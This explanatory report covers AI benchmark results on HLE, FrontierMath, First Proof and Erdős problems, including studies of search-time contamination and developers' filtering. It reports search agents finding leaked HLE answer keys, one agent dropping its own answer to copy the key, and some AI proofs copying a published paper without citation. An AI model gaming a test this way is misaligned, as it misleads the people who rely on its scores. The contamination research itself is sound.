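A model can also find help in published work. No model had solved one Tier 4 problem until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up mathematics papers, as a mathematician would. Because the problems are unpublished, a search should not turn up the answer key.

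### HLE answers on the open web

A search can turn up HLE's answer key. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity in May and June 2025 and recorded every web page the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of HLE questions, each agent found a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The official copy there has access controls, but other users had uploaded copies without them. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the key differed, and gave the key's answer instead.

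The agents were more accurate on these questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. To check whether these questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and had the agents answer them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, accuracy on the whole test would fall by only about half a point, because so few questions were involved.

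Other sites may have leaked answers too. Perplexity's strongest agent scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed little of that gain. The agent's score dropped visibly when Han and colleagues limited it to pages from before HLE's release, which suggests that later pages about the test were helping. The size of this effect is uncertain because Perplexity's date filter is imperfect, and much of the gain from search could still come from legitimate research. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never opened a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

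In a later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks across the whole web. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, mainly on medical exams but also on 149 HLE questions. They report that contamination raised scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared in the search results (20.8%). But a wide range of pages on sites that host datasets or exam questions counted as suspicious. The agent retrieved the actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The true effect is probably closer to 2 points than to 4, although the detection software may have missed some leaks.

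AI developers now filter searches when they run HLE. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a list of sites blocked for both searching and opening pages. A second model reads the record of every attempt and flags any in which the first may have found the answer on a page about HLE. Anthropic's staff check the flagged cases and mark the confirmed ones as wrong. When an improved version of this check found three more cases, Anthropic lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also includes a list of blocked sites.

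Not every developer reports such measures. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that unfiltered searches may inflate scores and puts a badge on agents whose developers mention some kind of filtering.

Filtering a search does not help if the questions were in the model's training data. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6 included web pages up to May 2025, four months after HLE's release. Test makers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that identifies every copy of the test, to help developers remove those copies from training data. HLE has one, but Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face from which other users had removed it.

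## What the rising scores show about expertise

Web search can add a few points to an HLE score by finding leaked answers. But the best scores without tools have also risen, by about 50 points since April 2025. In the table, "tools" means web search, usually together with the ability to run code.

| Date | Model | HLE without tools (%) | HLE with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | – |
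| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.0 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.1 | 65.0 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4 | – |

These scores are only roughly comparable. The last two in the "without tools" column come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which leaves out questions with images. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini to judge Claude Mythos Preview's answers to HLE. Some models also refuse to answer some questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions because of Anthropic's safety policies and still scored 53%, a record for that test. Because the answer key contains errors, a perfect model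 would probably score between 74% and 85%, so a model at 65% already gets most of the available points.

Epoch AI's own tests of FrontierMath produced all the scores in the next table.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 (%) | Tier 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best of six models | v1 | 2 or less | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | v1 | about 10 | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | – | 13 |
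| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50 | 38 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87 | 88 |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 97.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | v2 | – | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. A month later, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 in a run Epoch AI started on 29 September. Tier 4 can therefore no longer rank the strongest models, although it still separates weaker ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 39% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 17%.

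The corrections of June 2026 account for part of the rise. GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI ran on both versions of Tier 4, scored 13% on v1 and 19.5% on v2. If GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% had grown by the same factor, it would have been just under 60%. On that rough estimate, about two thirds of the climb from 38% to 97.6% came from better models. The scaffold also varied. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff entered the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because Epoch's usual software kept timing out.

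### How AI companies use the scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and says in the next paragraph that it "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". HLE appears only in a table near the end, where GPT-6 Astra scores below all three Claude models with a listed result. Companies choose which tests to emphasize, so readers of launch announcements will mostly see the tests that the new model won.

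OpenAI mentions in the same sentence as the FrontierMath score that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished work, including solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours.

In 2025, AI executives compared their models to people with PhDs. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, Elon Musk said that on academic questions it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". At the time, Grok 4 could answer about a quarter of HLE's questions without tools. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using GPT-5 to talking with a PhD-level expert.

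Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of current science, but that it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". They included this caveat even though they thought in early 2025 that models might pass 50% by the end of the year.

Universities award a PhD for original research, which neither test requires. Even for closed-ended questions, "PhD level" is hard to check on HLE. Hardly anyone could answer questions on all of Biblical Hebrew syllables, hummingbird tendons and category theory, so a model can easily beat any one person across the whole exam. Testing whether it matches experts would require comparing it with specialists in each subject.

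### Short answers and proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs, but in early 2025 a model could do well on FrontierMath and still be poor at writing them. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32%, yet the public version of the model apparently could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires proofs. This surprised even Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who had expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Olympiad after OpenAI announced that it had scored 25%.

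A problem from a Hungarian school competition gives an idea of what o3-mini lacked. A grasshopper jumps around on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once? The model repeatedly gave the wrong answer, though several ninth-graders solved the problem.

The answer is yes, and the proof needs one idea. Suppose the grasshopper is at $c$, the smallest number it has not visited is $m$, and the smallest jump length it has not used is $d$. If $m=c+d$, it jumps straight to $m$. Otherwise it makes three jumps,

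$$c\;\to\;N\;\to\;N+d\;\to\;m,$$

where $N$ is so large that both landing places and both long jumps are new. Either way it has now used $d$ and visited $m$, and by repeating the procedure it eventually reaches every number and uses every length. No long calculation is involved, and knowledge of advanced mathematics would not help.

Contests that require a numerical answer tend to reward recognising a familiar idea and calculating accurately. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which allows about 12 minutes per problem, a practised contestant often sees the main idea at once and then has to calculate without a slip. People who write such problems find it surprisingly hard to make them creative. FrontierMath was designed to avoid this weakness, but some of its problems may still have been routine for anyone who knew the field. OpenAI's results for o3-mini are consistent with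 that possibility, since the model solved 28% of the hardest problems and 32% overall. If the problems that are harder for mathematicians were also much harder for the model, the gap should have been wider. In Epoch AI's own tests, however, the model did much better on the easiest tier.

Glazer replied that the public o3-mini was a poor guide to the system that scored 32%, which had far more time to reason, so the comparison with the Olympiad was partly unfair. He conceded that keeping the problems private made it harder for the public to understand what an improvement meant.

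Epoch AI tried to establish a human baseline in spring 2025. It divided about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems, with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%.

This baseline is too low to represent expert ability. With four or five people to a team, the time limit allowed a little under one person-hour per problem, whereas a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Wrong answer keys may also have lowered the teams' scores. The June 2026 audit offers another rough comparison. Mathematicians who chose their own topics and could take as long as they liked still produced a faulty problem or answer 42% of the time. The best models of late 2026 are probably more reliable than most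 experts at long calculations that must end in one exact number.

However, a correct answer does not always show the skill that the question's author meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently earned a point by finding the 2011 preprint and doing a shorter calculation. Knowing where to look is part of expertise, but the score alone cannot distinguish it from mastery of the intended technique.

### Proofs marked by mathematicians

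First Proof directly tests the ability to write proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which mathematicians contributed ten questions that they had answered in their own research but not published. Each had a proof of at most eight pages. One contributor estimated that a strong graduate student in the right field would need two or three weeks for his problem. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty experts judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, much like a paper submitted to a journal.

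In June 2026, seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which models from several companies check one another. It solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are ranges because some proofs were on the borderline between minor and major revisions. One proof, in probability theory, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

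The referees also found faults that a short-answer test would miss. Many proofs covered routine steps in great detail but gave too little on the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. Several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with the same labels, and two of them did not cite it. ProofCouncil answered part of a question about an inequality, for certain values of a parameter $p$, with an argument that the referees thought new. But the answer did not identify its main tool as a version of a known conjecture. A specialist who recognised the conjecture could have used an existing theorem to settle every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$ as well.

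The next round, in October, had proofs of up to 12 pages and a penalty for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts, and even ProofCouncil's writing got a negative average score in a third of cases.

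First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also lists a system called Humanize, which used Kimi K3. All its submissions contained major errors. Kimi K3 had scored 39% on Tier 4, so if it were equally likely to solve a First Proof problem, the chance of ten failures would be

$$(1-0.39)^{10}\approx0.7\%.$$

The scaffold may partly explain this result, and the two sets of problems may not be equally hard. Still, the result suggests that some current models can get a middling FrontierMath score with little ability to prove anything at research level, so the old objection to short-answer problems applies to them. The objection is much weaker for the leading models, because they do well on both sets of problems.

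### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath and First Proof both use problems whose answers someone already knows. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch AI first tested it in March 2026. It made one set of new observations, but they were of a kind that the problem's author had foreseen and thought uninteresting. An AI solved a problem from the list for the first time that month.

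Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several much larger results that followed, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample on 19 July and said that he had found it using Claude Fable 5. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of them contain full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each took about three hours of the kind of computing available to paying ChatGPT customers, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

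These results remove much of the doubt about whether models that do well on FrontierMath can do real mathematics. They are weaker evidence of how often a model will succeed. In a lecture in 2026, Terence Tao pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures, and that they rarely disclose how much mathematicians guided the model. OpenAI did disclose its failures in October. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 papers represent a success rate of 9%, or 6% if only full solutions are counted.

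To measure the rate under fixed conditions, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AIs on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom selected for interest and difficulty. Each AI had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other AIs solved none.

The same model has scored 97.6% on Tier 4, 70% on First Proof and 3% on the Erdős problems. Generations of mathematicians have failed on the Erdős problems, and few people alive could solve two of them, so the 3% does not show that the model is below expert level. Together, the three scores show that scoring near 100% on problems with known answers is weak evidence of the ability to do research, where nobody can say in advance whether a problem is within reach.

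### Ability outside mathematics

Skill in mathematics does not seem to carry over evenly to other subjects. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives scores on both tests for four models.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 (%) | HLE with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 63.6 |

GPT-6 Astra is 24 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 6 points behind it on HLE. The HLE gap is even more surprising because 41% of the questions are mathematics. If GPT-6 Astra matched the answer key on 80% of those, its overall score of 57.2% would mean it matched the key on only about 41% of the others. Some of the difference between companies may come from their search tools and scaffolds, and some from disputed answers in the key. But many HLE questions depend on a fact that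 few people know, and skill at research mathematics doesn't help with those.

Everyday office work is even less like either test. OpenAI also reports scores on AutomationBench, which gives models multi-step tasks in simulated business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, even though GPT-6 Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE.

Nobody could have predicted the other Claude models' AutomationBench results from their HLE and FrontierMath scores either. Claude Fable 5 matched Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 and was about a point behind it on HLE, but scored only 17.4% on AutomationBench. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9%, even though it was nearly 15 points behind Fable 5 on Tier 4.
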